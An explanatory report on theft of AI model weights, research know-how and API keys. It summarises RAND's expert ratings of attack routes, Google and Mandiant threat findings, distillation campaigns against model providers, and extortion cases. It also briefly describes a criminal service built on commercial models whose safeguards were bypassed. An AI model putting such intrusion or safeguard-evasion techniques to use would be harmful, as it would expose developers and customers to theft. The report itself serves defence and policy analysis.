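# Theft of AI models, training assets and API credentials: what threat intelligence shows

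## What attackers can take from an AI developer, and who reports it

Theft of AI models is the unauthorised taking of a trained model, the material a developer uses to make one, or paid access to one. A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers acquired in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their developers mostly keep the model files private and sell access over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send questions and receive answers. Companies in fields such as medicine and media also train their own models, so they could be victims too.

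"Model theft" can mean three different acts, and evidence of one is not evidence of the others. An intruder can break into a network and copy the model's files. Someone else can steal a customer's key and use the model where it is already hosted, at the customer's expense. Or a rival can open an account, ask the model a very large number of questions and train another model on the answers, without breaking into anything. Any traces of the first act are on the developer's own systems. The second tends to show up as an unusual charge on the customer's bill, and the third is visible mainly as a pattern in the provider's usage records.

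Specialists also blur the distinction between stealing a model's weights and copying the model through its outputs. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, lists such copying among the ways to steal weights. It treats "model extraction" and "model distillation" as separate attacks, while Google uses the two terms for the same thing.

### The assets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model without the restrictions and monitoring the developer put around it. They are stored on the servers that answer customers' requests and anywhere staff have made further copies. In 2024 RAND was still urging leading developers to gather those copies onto a small number of guarded systems. A thief avoids most of the expense of making a model. RAND cited published estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and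 nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, though the structure of the weights may reveal it. The weights of a leading model can run to terabytes, and a defender can look for that much data leaving the network. But the owner cannot recall a copy once it is out, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked.

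Training assets are what goes into making a model: datasets, training code, experiment records, methods, and the human feedback that developers collect to improve a model's answers. Datasets vary in value. Developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, as RAND points out, so a competitor can get much of the same text without stealing anything. The valuable part is the data exclusive to the owner, such as private records or human feedback, though outside suppliers may also hold some of it. The owner can't undo the theft of a dataset, just as it can't undo the theft of model weights.

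*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes research know-how as spread across developers' hard drives, documents, collaboration tools and staff members' memories. It ranges from a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code to ideas that fit in a sentence or two, which a person could give away in conversation at a party. Know-how is worth stealing because better methods achieve the same performance with less hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months.

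Stolen weights give a thief one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but would have had a lasting advantage in making models useful. To use a stolen method, the rival needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. The owner cannot take a stolen method back, but some innovations confer an advantage for only a few weeks before others find them or something better comes along.

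An API key is a secret string that lets software use a paid online service, billed to the key's owner. Customers keep keys in source code, configuration files and laptops, so the model's developer controls only part of the exposure. Infostealers, malware that collects passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers, gather them in bulk. One credential stealer, QUIETVAULT, used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to search for access tokens to code repositories, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly summary from Google's incident-response firm. A thief with a working key can use the model but doesn't get a copy of it. Running AI models at someone else's expense, whether through stolen keys, hijacked accounts or exposed servers, is called LLMjacking. The owner can make a stolen key worthless by revoking it, but this doesn't undo the charges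 already run up or recover any data the thief read with it.

Unlike the other assets, a model's outputs are available to anyone with an account. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". Developers normally use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but providers forbid rivals from using it on their models. A distillation campaign is the large-scale collection of outputs without permission in order to train another model. The collector gets an imitation of the behaviour sampled, perhaps in coding or in one language, but not the weights. The provider can close the accounts, but the collector keeps the outputs already gathered. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) calls the practice a form of intellectual property theft, though the rule it cites is Google's own terms of service.

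### The attackers

State-backed groups, which analysts assess to be working for a government and reports often call APTs ("advanced persistent threats"), have the broadest reasons to want all of these assets. Stolen methods or weights can offset a shortage of chips, and a government may also want a capable model without its maker's restrictions. Criminals want money. They can resell or use stolen access, or threaten to publish stolen data unless the victim pays, which is known as data theft extortion. Competitors want to develop faster and more cheaply, and copying a model's outputs suits them well because it doesn't require breaking in. Employees may want a better job elsewhere, a business of their own, payment from one of the other parties, or revenge.

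These types overlap. North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, are both employees and state agents. A thief of any kind may also use a supply-chain compromise, which reaches the victim through software or a supplier the victim trusts.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources rather than motive. The lowest is roughly one person with several days and up to $1,000, and the highest is 1,000 specialists with years and up to $1 billion. The third class, defined as about ten professionals with several months and $1 million, includes both criminal syndicates and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than that, but legitimate access makes up for the difference, and RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Many state-backed groups are one class higher, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million for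 a single operation.

There is much less evidence on how often each type of attacker targets AI in particular. Across victims of all kinds, 41% of the clusters of hostile activity that Mandiant observed in 2025 sought money and 16% engaged in espionage, compared with 55% and 8% in 2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported no direct attacks on Google's own models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. The copying attempts it found came from private companies and researchers.

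### How a threat-intelligence report comes about

Threat intelligence is the study of who attacks computer systems, how, and why. Security companies and large technology firms publish most of it, drawing on four kinds of source material.

Incident investigations provide the most solid evidence. A company that finds or learns of an intruder hires responders, who reconstruct what happened from its logs, disks and network records. Mandiant bases its yearly figures on more than 500,000 hours of such work in 2025. Responders see the victim's systems from the inside, which nobody else does, but only at companies that hire them.

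Malware analysts take apart an attacker's program to learn what it collects, where it sends the data, and sometimes how its author worked. In the May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, for example, Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded "with high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to help find and exploit a software flaw. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on the style of the attack script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

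Telemetry is a provider's own record of requests, accounts, payments and network addresses. It is almost the only place where copying a model through its outputs can be detected. The provider can see who asked what and how often, but not what the customer did with the answers.

The fourth source is the criminal market, where researchers read forums and sales channels to see which keys, accounts and data are on offer. Sellers lie, so a claim to have a company's model is weak evidence until someone has examined a sample. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a service called Xanthorox that claimed to be an independent AI model but ran on commercial models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Some researchers also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do to them.

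### Attribution and confidence

Attribution is a judgement of who was behind an attack, including how sure the analysts are. Investigators trace the infrastructure, such as the servers that sent commands to the malware, then consider this evidence alongside the likely motive and what governments and other firms have found. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of cyberattacks prepared for the US Congress, adds that investigators should consider competing theories before naming an attacker.

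Analysts often cannot tell who is behind an attack. Mandiant's analysts, and now Google's, then give the activity a UNC number, for "uncategorised", so that they can publish what they know before they identify the attacker. UNC6508, for example, is a cluster with suspected links to China. Mandiant argues that too high a bar for merging clusters would leave defenders waiting. As a result, the same group can have several names. The criminal group UNC6780 is also called TeamPCP. SecurityBrief UK reports that Google has begun to give two-word names to the groups it understands better, while Google Threat Intelligence Group keeps the UNC label for clusters at an early stage of investigation.

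Organisations define confidence terms differently. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* reserves "confirmed" for full confidence, so a link held with high or moderate confidence is only "suspected", and one held with low confidence is "possible". The Congressional Research Service uses "high confidence" to mean belief beyond a reasonable doubt, with no viable alternative. The security company Sophos warns in its *Confidence assessment* that a high-confidence judgement may still be wrong. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, acknowledges that people in the field have long thought attribution "more art than science". To change that, it now scores each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility.

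Governments can draw on secret intelligence, but this does not necessarily make their public accusations easier to check. Only some of the accusations examined in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* mention evidence, and only a few state a level of confidence.

Readers need to check the evidence behind each attribution made "with high confidence". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the phrase when it attributes three distillation campaigns to named Chinese laboratories, citing network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can judge the method but can't verify that the evidence points to those laboratories.

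### What these sources miss

Victims decide most of what the public learns about these thefts. A company that has lost a model may stay silent out of concern for how customers and investors would react, unless the law requires disclosure. Investigators usually protect their clients by describing them only by sector and region, so outsiders cannot check the case or tell whether two reports describe the same one.

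Published cases probably overstate the share of crime and understate that of espionage, because spying is more likely to go unnoticed. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 14% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Spies have good reason to stay hidden. The median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before discovery, but the median for espionage was 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy tool, averaged 393. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the records that would have shown files leaving may no longer exist by the time anyone looks.

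Missing logs can also lead to overreporting. Mandiant notes that a victim that can't determine the scope of an intrusion may have to assume the worst and disclose that. So some announced "thefts" may be intrusions in which nobody knows what, if anything, the attacker took.

The publishers have their own interests. Google's threat reports include an invitation to "Get a Demo", and Mandiant recommends Google's own security framework among its remedies. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy that it already favoured and that would hamper the rivals it accuses. These interests give more reason to doubt a company's choice of cases and its recommendations than to doubt that a logged event took place. A few findings go against the publisher's interest, which makes them somewhat more credible. For example, Mandiant, which could profit from alarm about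 AI, says that it does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

### Four grades of evidence

Headlines about theft run together events that differ a great deal in what they cost the victim. Four grades keep them apart.

An attempt means the evidence shows only that someone tried. For example, someone sends a researcher a phishing message, or sends a model a burst of prompts designed to extract its hidden reasoning and the provider's systems block them.

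Access means that the attacker reached a place from which they could take the asset, for instance by logging in to a server that held weights. Many investigations establish only access, because the surviving records show the login but not the network traffic.

Exfiltration is confirmed only when there is evidence that data left the organisation's systems without permission. This evidence can be network logs or a sample of the data shown by the thief, but an extortionist's claim alone is not enough. When someone copies a model's behaviour from its answers, the closest equivalent is the provider's record of delivering those answers to the accounts in question.

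Confirmed use means there is evidence that someone used what was taken, such as by running stolen weights, building a stolen method into a product, or training a model on collected outputs. For most assets this is the hardest grade to reach, because the use happens on the thief's own machines. API keys are the exception, because the owner often notices the use first, as unexplained charges, and the investigator then has to find out how the thief got the key.

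The grades measure what happened to the asset, not who was responsible. A company can be certain that its model was stolen without knowing who has it. A provider may be certain which laboratory sent the prompts but lack proof that the laboratory used the replies for training.

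## Expert assessments of how models and research secrets could be stolen

Victims disclose few thefts, so much of what people believe about the danger comes from asking specialists what an attacker could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that produced the five classes of attacker described above, lists 38 ways of getting at a model's weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. RAND's later work builds on this study.

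### How RAND drew up the list

RAND interviewed 32 people. Eighteen worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and the rest were government security specialists, people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. Experience inside the companies makes the 18 well informed, but current staff also had a stake in how demanding the recommendations were.

The researchers then looked for a real attack in which each technique had worked. They listed a technique if they found one, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public. The vast majority of the listed techniques have a real precedent. But the precedents come from attacks on all kinds of computer systems, including those of casinos and power plants, so they don't show that anyone has used the techniques on an AI developer.

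For each technique, the experts estimated the chance that one attacker of a given class would succeed against one target. The study reports these estimates in bands of 20 percentage points, from "up to 20%" to "more than 80%". RAND asked the experts to comment on draft scores and held workshops where they could debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the techniques, and the researchers set the final scores by judging where opinion centred, not by calculating an average.

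The 38 techniques fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks, unusual access to networks (such as eavesdropping), physical entry, supply-chain compromise, and human intelligence.

Running unauthorised code means making a computer carry out an attacker's instructions, often through a flaw in its software. The precedents in Nevo and colleagues include Operation Aurora, a campaign of deceptive messages that compromised trade secrets at Google and other leading US companies, and Triangulation, in which spyware infected the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. An attacker can also look for a flaw in a program that almost everyone uses, as with the WannaCry malware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.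 The most prized flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and hasn't fixed. The experts put a lone professional's chance of finding and exploiting one at 20–40%, and a criminal syndicate's at 60–80%.

Using someone else's credentials takes less skill. An attacker may trick an employee into helping (social engineering), find a password or key that someone left exposed, or use one stolen login to obtain a more powerful one. Even an amateur had a 40–60% chance of some success with social engineering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who draw on the 2024 study's examples, cite the breach of the password manager LastPass as a case where attackers used one login to gain another with more access. They also repeat a figure relevant to stolen API keys, that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes programmers saved to the code-sharing site GitHub contained an unprotected secret.

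Human intelligence means getting secrets through people. An attacker can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get a candidate of their own hired. The experts estimated that criminals would have a 60–80% chance of success with bribery or blackmail, but no more than a 20% chance of planting a candidate. They put the chance of planting a candidate at 40–60% for leading state-backed groups and over 80% for the most capable states on their highest-priority operations.

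Nevo and colleagues gave low scores to distillation, which means copying a model through its outputs. They put the chance of success at 20–40% for criminals and for leading state-backed groups, and at 40–60% for the top class of attacker. Most of the experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific attacks, which the study marks as likely to change quickly. Google and Anthropic have since reported attempts to copy their models through distillation. These reports don't prove the experts wrong, because the scores estimate how well the technique works, not how many people will try it.

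### What the scores can and cannot tell

RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained, so a high score does not necessarily mean a high chance of losing the model. If a theft takes three steps in a row, each with a 70% chance of success, the whole theft succeeds about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Repeated attempts raise the odds. A technique with a 30% chance per attempt has an 83% chance of working at least once in five independent tries, and Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year at the level of the fourth class.

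The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only the protections that anyone can buy, not an AI laboratory with its own security team. They describe the most capable member of each class at the technique in question, so a 60–80% score for the third class doesn't mean that criminal syndicates and insiders both have that chance of success. For these reasons, the figures probably overstate the risk to a laboratory that has invested in security.

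However, the list is limited to techniques the experts knew about or could imagine. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The researchers therefore assume that capable states have techniques that aren't on the list. They also warn against judging what a state can do by the price of an attack, because a state that has already paid to develop a tool can reuse it for very little.

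The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Their answers were similar on ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical entry, attacks through suppliers and human intelligence. Nevo and colleagues also give different counts of the techniques that only states could manage, with "about a dozen" in the summary, eight in the body of the study and nine in the table of scores. The scores are best taken as a rough ordering.

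These assessments do not measure how often theft occurs. The estimates assume an attacker who has already decided to try to steal a model's weights, and the experts did not estimate how many such attackers there are. One successful precedent was enough for a technique to be listed, however often attackers use it.

### Five levels of defence

Nevo and colleagues matched the five classes of attacker with five security levels. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level where the attacker would have more than a 20% chance of success without it.

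A system at Level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and a system at Level 2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals. Both levels rely on ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and multi-factor authentication. Level 2 does not account for insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level, according to the study. Level 3 requires a programme for detecting insider threats, and the few employees who work with the weights must access them through software that makes copying difficult.

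Level 4 is meant to withstand most routine operations by leading state-backed groups. At this level, the study recommends building the critical protections, including limits on what leaves the system, into hardware rather than relying on software alone. Level 5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. It requires keeping a model's weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving customers. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at Level 3 to four at Level 4 and eight at Level 5.

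A system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attackers, but one at Level 5, the highest, "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought Level 5 was not yet achievable. They thought that some of the necessary measures could take five years to develop, and that laboratories would probably need help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought Level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Much of the disagreement came from concern about productivity, because restricting access to a model makes it harder for researchers to work on it.

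### Stealing an idea

The 2024 study did not cover research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined it in a study RAND published on 20 July 2026. They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some improve training, some improve a model after its main training, and others make the finished model run faster or answer better. The definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already publicly known in the field.

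Theft of know-how is harder to notice than theft of model weights because it doesn't require copying large files. A photograph of a screen may be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how easy it is to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The mechanism is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

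How exposed an idea is depends on its size, how many staff need it for their work, where they keep it, and what outsiders can work out for themselves. A rival may infer part of a model's design from its answers and speed, without stealing anything. Other ideas, such as a subtle training trick, leave no visible sign in the finished product.

The study lists 44 routes to this know-how. Six are new:

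- approaching former employees
- drawing secrets out of people in conversation
- surveillance from outside the organisation
- surveillance from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model gives secrets away

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the other 38 were carried over from the 2024 study, although the two lists don't match entry for entry. For example, distillation is missing from the later list.

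The participants worried most about human intelligence, though much of that concern was about staff accidentally giving something away in casual conversation or at a conference, rather than about recruited spies. They also judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs: exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, social engineering, and compromised software from outside suppliers. These routes work mainly because of defenders' mistakes, so they require little skill. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the laboratory requires physical access or connections with manufacturers, which amateurs rarely have.

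Security staff at leading AI companies raised a newer worry about the companies' own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase might show researchers material from projects they have no permission to see.

The evidence behind these judgements is thinner than in 2024. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a two-day meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. The researchers also conducted eight 45-minute interviews. Most participants worked in security, and the study lists only one under AI research. Participants' backgrounds seem to have influenced some answers. Some people from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential for defending against states.

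The scoring also differed. Participants answered yes or no to whether a route was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the totals to a five-point scale. A top score therefore seems to mean that nearly everyone said yes, whereas in 2024 it meant a chance of success above 80%, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

The defences again come in five levels, but the main principle is now compartmentalisation, or dividing up the secrets so that few people hold a complete set. This starts at Level 2 as an informal habit of telling only the teams that need to know. By Level 5, staff can't work remotely on the protected ideas, their travel is restricted, and some may have to live on site. Few researchers seem likely to accept these conditions. Even the participants who favoured strong security didn't dispute how much it would cost.

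### How well do laboratories meet the levels?

Both studies comment on the laboratories' defences, but neither inspected them. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures, including an insider-threat programme and attack exercises by outside specialists. They wrote that leading developers had not yet fully adopted these measures, though most were achievable within about a year. They named no companies, but they had some basis for this judgement because 14 of their interviewees were current staff of such companies.

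Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for Levels 1 and 2. They infer this because the measures closely follow normal industry practice. If so, these developers would be protected against amateurs and opportunists, but not necessarily against a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee, which Level 3 is meant to stop.

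Others have started to turn RAND's top security level, Level 5, into a specification. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts that level as its goal and sets out requirements for the data centres where developers build and run advanced models. Inspectors can check data centres against these requirements, but someone still has to carry out the inspections. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules similarly names verification as one of four things an effective regime needs.

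### The routes predicted

The percentages below are Nevo and colleagues' estimates of the chance that a technique brings an attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company. The last column gives Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' view on research know-how. The cases in later sections can show which of these routes attackers have used.

| Route | Weights: criminals or insiders | Weights: leading state-backed groups | Research know-how |
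|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Over 80% | Over 80% | Feasible for every class |
| Exposed passwords and keys | 60–80% | Over 80% | Feasible for every class |
| Compromised outside software | 60–80% | Over 80% | Feasible for every class |
| Zero-day flaws | 60–80% | Over 80% | On the list |
| Bribery or blackmail of staff | 60–80% | 60–80% | In the category of most concern |
| Planted job candidates | Up to 20% | 40–60% | In the category of most concern |
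| Former employees | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | Feasible for every class |
| Distillation | 20–40% | 20–40% | Not on the list |

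## Intrusions that took models and AI research: what incident investigators report

Investigators who respond to break-ins can report what some attackers have done, whereas RAND's experts estimated what attackers could do to an AI developer. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which draws on the work of Mandiant's responders, published a detailed public series of such reports in 2026, with editions of its *AI Threat Tracker* on 12 February, 11 May, 8 September and 16 November. In February it reported no direct attacks by state-backed groups on leading models. By September it was describing the theft of a proprietary model, source code and AI research from organisations in several industries. None of those victims is known to be a frontier laboratory, one of the few companies that develop the most capable models.

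### Google's findings from February to September

In its February finding, Google (2026) said only that it had not observed "direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" by state-backed groups. That statement could be true even if, in 2025, a state-backed group sent a phishing email to an engineer, a criminal gang attacked a frontier model, or someone attacked a model that a hospital had trained for its own use. GTIG also might not hear of a break-in that a rival laboratory investigated with its own staff.

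In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described supply-chain compromises of the packages AI applications depend on, such as free code that connects a program to a model. The criminal group UNC6780 uses these compromises mainly to collect passwords and keys. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that UNC6780 also reached proprietary data it could sell or use for extortion.

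Google Threat Intelligence Group published the third edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, in September. Much of it concerns attackers' use of AI, but it also covers thefts of AI assets in the second quarter of 2026. Its evidence comes from Mandiant's investigations, tracking of known groups and defences on Google's platforms, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

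The September findings on intrusions cover a long espionage campaign by the China-linked cluster UNC6508 and extortion cases in which criminals stole AI material along with other company data.

### UNC6508: AI as one search term among many

The group's targets included well-known hospitals, academic medical centres and military health institutions. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* also lists professional advocacy groups. The activity began in September 2023 and continued until at least November 2025. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers went undetected in North American research institutions for a year* (2026) describes how the group operated.

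The group got in through REDCap, a web application that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Google could not determine how the intruders first entered the REDCap servers, although it saw them probing several targets for old, vulnerable versions of REDCap. The intruders explored the internal network and collected passwords for databases and for service accounts, which are accounts that programs use. They also left a web shell, a small file on the server that let them come back and upload more files.

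Three months after the first break-in they installed INFINITERED, malware written specifically for REDCap. It altered the application's own files and had three parts:

- The first part waited for an administrator to upgrade REDCap, then inserted the malicious code into the new version. An upgrade, the usual cure for outdated software, would therefore not have removed it.
- The second recorded the usernames and passwords that people typed into the login page and stored them in a table that REDCap already used for another purpose.
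- The third was a backdoor that took its orders from cookies, the small pieces of data a browser sends along with its requests. Through it the group could run commands, query the database and copy files.

More than a year after first getting in, the intruders used a stolen password to access an administrator's account and turned to the victim's email. Business email systems let administrators set compliance rules, which scan messages for patterns such as card numbers and block or copy any that match. The intruders wrote a rule named "Patroit" that searched for words they chose and forwarded every matching message to a Gmail account they controlled. CyberScoop notes that this technique doesn't rely on malware, so a malware scan would not detect it. The group also routed its traffic through American network addresses to blend in.

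The rule is the best evidence of what the group wanted. The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) reports nearly 150 search terms, including AI. Google's analysts thought the terms reflected an interest in geo-strategic policy, military strategy, advanced technology and medical research. The list also included the email addresses and phone numbers of people in these fields. Some terms were misspelled, which suggests that a person maintained the list by hand.

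Some descriptions of the campaign give AI more prominence than these search terms do. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* presents UNC6508 as a group that specifically targets proprietary AI research. Khushal's forum copy of *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* shows that Google's own headline in June also put AI first among the subjects the group was pursuing. The search terms support a weaker claim, that AI was one interest within a broad intelligence-gathering effort. The published findings describe the filter but not the messages it caught. Those messages could well include research plans, drafts and results, but they are unlikely to contain a model's weights.

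Google links UNC6508 to China and says the group's interests match those of the Chinese state. That match alone would be weak evidence, since other governments also want American defence research. UNC6508 doesn't overlap with any publicly known group. A Google researcher told CyberScoop that there was some evidence of a large organisation with several sub-teams, but that this was unconfirmed.

Google notified the victims it had found in the United States and Canada, offered them help and disrupted some of the group's infrastructure. It believes these are probably a fraction of all the victims, and the group remains active. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September the group was also running AI inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victim pays for the computing, and no outside AI provider sees the requests. The group is stealing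 computing power rather than a model, but this shows that it could run a stolen model if it had one.

### Models and code held for ransom

In the healthcare case, which Mandiant investigated, the attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model, then threatened to release the material unless the victim paid. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* reports that they also took company data and AI research data. Of the thefts Google described in September, this is the clearest example of an intruder stealing the model itself.

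By the grades set out earlier, it counts as exfiltration, though outsiders can't inspect Mandiant's records. There is no sign that anyone has run the model. Neither Mitchell nor ITmedia explains how the attackers got in, what the model did or whether the victim paid. The loss is hard to judge without knowing what the model did, because a healthcare company's "proprietary model" could range from the product of years of laboratory work to a lightly adapted version of a free one.

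The other victim was a company focused on generating media with AI. The thieves took source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and secrets (passwords and keys), and used them in an extortion attempt. Prompts here are the company's written instructions for how a model should behave in its product. Skills are packaged instructions and files for a particular task, and model scripts are probably the programs that train or run a model.

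That list doesn't include weights, so the thieves may have taken everything around the model but not the model. If the company built its product on somebody else's model, as many do, it may have had no weights of its own. In that case, its prompts and code could be most of what sets it apart from its competitors.

Infosecurity Magazine reports several other extortion cases in the same quarter, affecting technology, healthcare, pharmaceutical, and media and entertainment organisations in North America and Europe. It gives no total, so people outside Google cannot tell how many there were.

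Extortionists' own claims are more detailed but less reliable. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, describes two separate campaigns against Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker. A group called FulcrumSec demanded $25 million and claimed to have 1.3 terabytes of data, including clinical trial information and drug research. A second attacker, TheUSERS007, demanded $50 million for what it said was over 16 gigabytes of AI-related material, including model weights, source code and datasets. It claimed to have found an exposed container registry, which is a store of ready-to-run software packages. Developers often package a model with the code that runs it, so an open registry can expose both. According to the news site DataBreaches, whose report ZeroFox cites, neither attacker got paid.

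FulcrumSec has since published files. The second release allegedly contains 30 AI models, 70 datasets and about half a terabyte of microscope images of cells, according to Paubox. Outsiders can now test that claim. ZeroFox places FulcrumSec's campaign in March 2026, but Paubox describes an attack in June. June may be when the case became public, since Lawfare reports that FulcrumSec contacted DataBreaches that month.

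Extortionists say they took both drug research and AI models from Novo Nordisk, which makes it resemble Mandiant's unnamed healthcare victim. None of these sources connects the two, and the resemblance is too weak to identify the victim. But they could be a single case, which a count of model thefts might include twice.

The claimed sizes are informative even if the claims are exaggerated. TheUSERS007 claimed to have weights, code and datasets totalling about 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a memory stick and be much harder to spot leaving a network than a leading language model. A specialised model may be small enough for thieves to take along with documents, even if they weren't looking for it.

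### Espionage aimed at AI laboratories' staff

Attackers had tried to reach the frontier laboratories before Google's series began. In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint described a campaign against people working on AI in American companies, universities and government. The sender used a free email account and an AI-themed message to persuade recipients to open an attached archive. The archive delivered SugarGh0st, a remote access trojan (malware that lets its operator control a computer and copy files from it). The May campaign went to fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which Proofpoint did not name. Proofpoint called the sender UNK_SweetSpecter and thought it might be after non-public information about generative AI.

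In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that SweetSpecter, a group it suspected was based in China, had targeted its employees. The attackers emailed staff at their work and personal addresses, posing as ChatGPT users who needed help, and attached an archive that would have installed the SugarGh0st malware. OpenAI said the attack had failed and that its defences had kept the messages out of corporate inboxes. RAND's experts had rated social engineering, the method used here, among the attack routes most likely to succeed.

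The method is weak evidence of what the senders wanted, because a trojan on an employee's laptop can copy whatever the employee can open, which might be weights, research notes or only email. Neither company showed what the senders would have taken if somebody had opened the attachment.

### The cases compared

| Victim's sector | Asset | Actor | Motive | Evidence grade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
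| Medical, academic and military research, North America | Email matching nearly 150 terms, AI among them | UNC6508, linked to China | Espionage | Exfiltration of email; amount of AI research unknown | Google notified victims and disrupted some infrastructure; group still active |
| Healthcare | Drug research, AI research data and a proprietary model | Unnamed extortionists | Money | Exfiltration, in a case Mandiant investigated | Threat to publish; payment unknown |
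| AI media generation | Source code, prompts, skills, model scripts and secrets | Unnamed extortionists | Money | Exfiltration, as reported by Google | Extortion attempt; payment unknown |
| Pharmaceuticals (Novo Nordisk) | 30 models and 70 datasets, allegedly | FulcrumSec | Money | Attacker's claim, with files published | No payment, according to DataBreaches |
| Pharmaceuticals (Novo Nordisk) | Model weights, code and datasets, allegedly | TheUSERS007 | Money | Attacker's claim | No payment, according to DataBreaches |
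| AI laboratory (OpenAI) | Unknown | SweetSpecter, suspected to be in China | Probably espionage | Attempt | OpenAI reported that it blocked the emails |

### Did the attacks change, or the reporting?

Espionage targeting AI assets began before the spring of 2026, although Google's reports, read in order, give the impression that attackers discovered these assets then. UNC6508 was active from September 2023. SecurityWeek notes that Google began tracking it in early 2025 and mentioned it in a report in February 2026. Google published its full analysis in June and listed the campaign among attacks on proprietary AI research in September. The known intrusions took place before most of this reporting, so the main change was in how much Google disclosed and how it categorized the campaign.

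The February statement is consistent with this. UNC6508, the state-linked group Google was tracking, was looking for AI research, but its known victims were research institutions, whose email it read. It did not attack a frontier model, so Google could track it and still report no direct attacks by state-backed groups on such models. The OpenAI phishing also shows that suspected Chinese interest in the people who build leading models dates to at least 2024.

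Late discovery makes it even harder to tell when a change happened. Spies often go unnoticed for months, and UNC6508 stayed hidden for over a year. A group that broke into an AI company in December 2025 might well have still been undetected when Google published its February report. A finding that no such intrusions were observed in a given year is therefore provisional.

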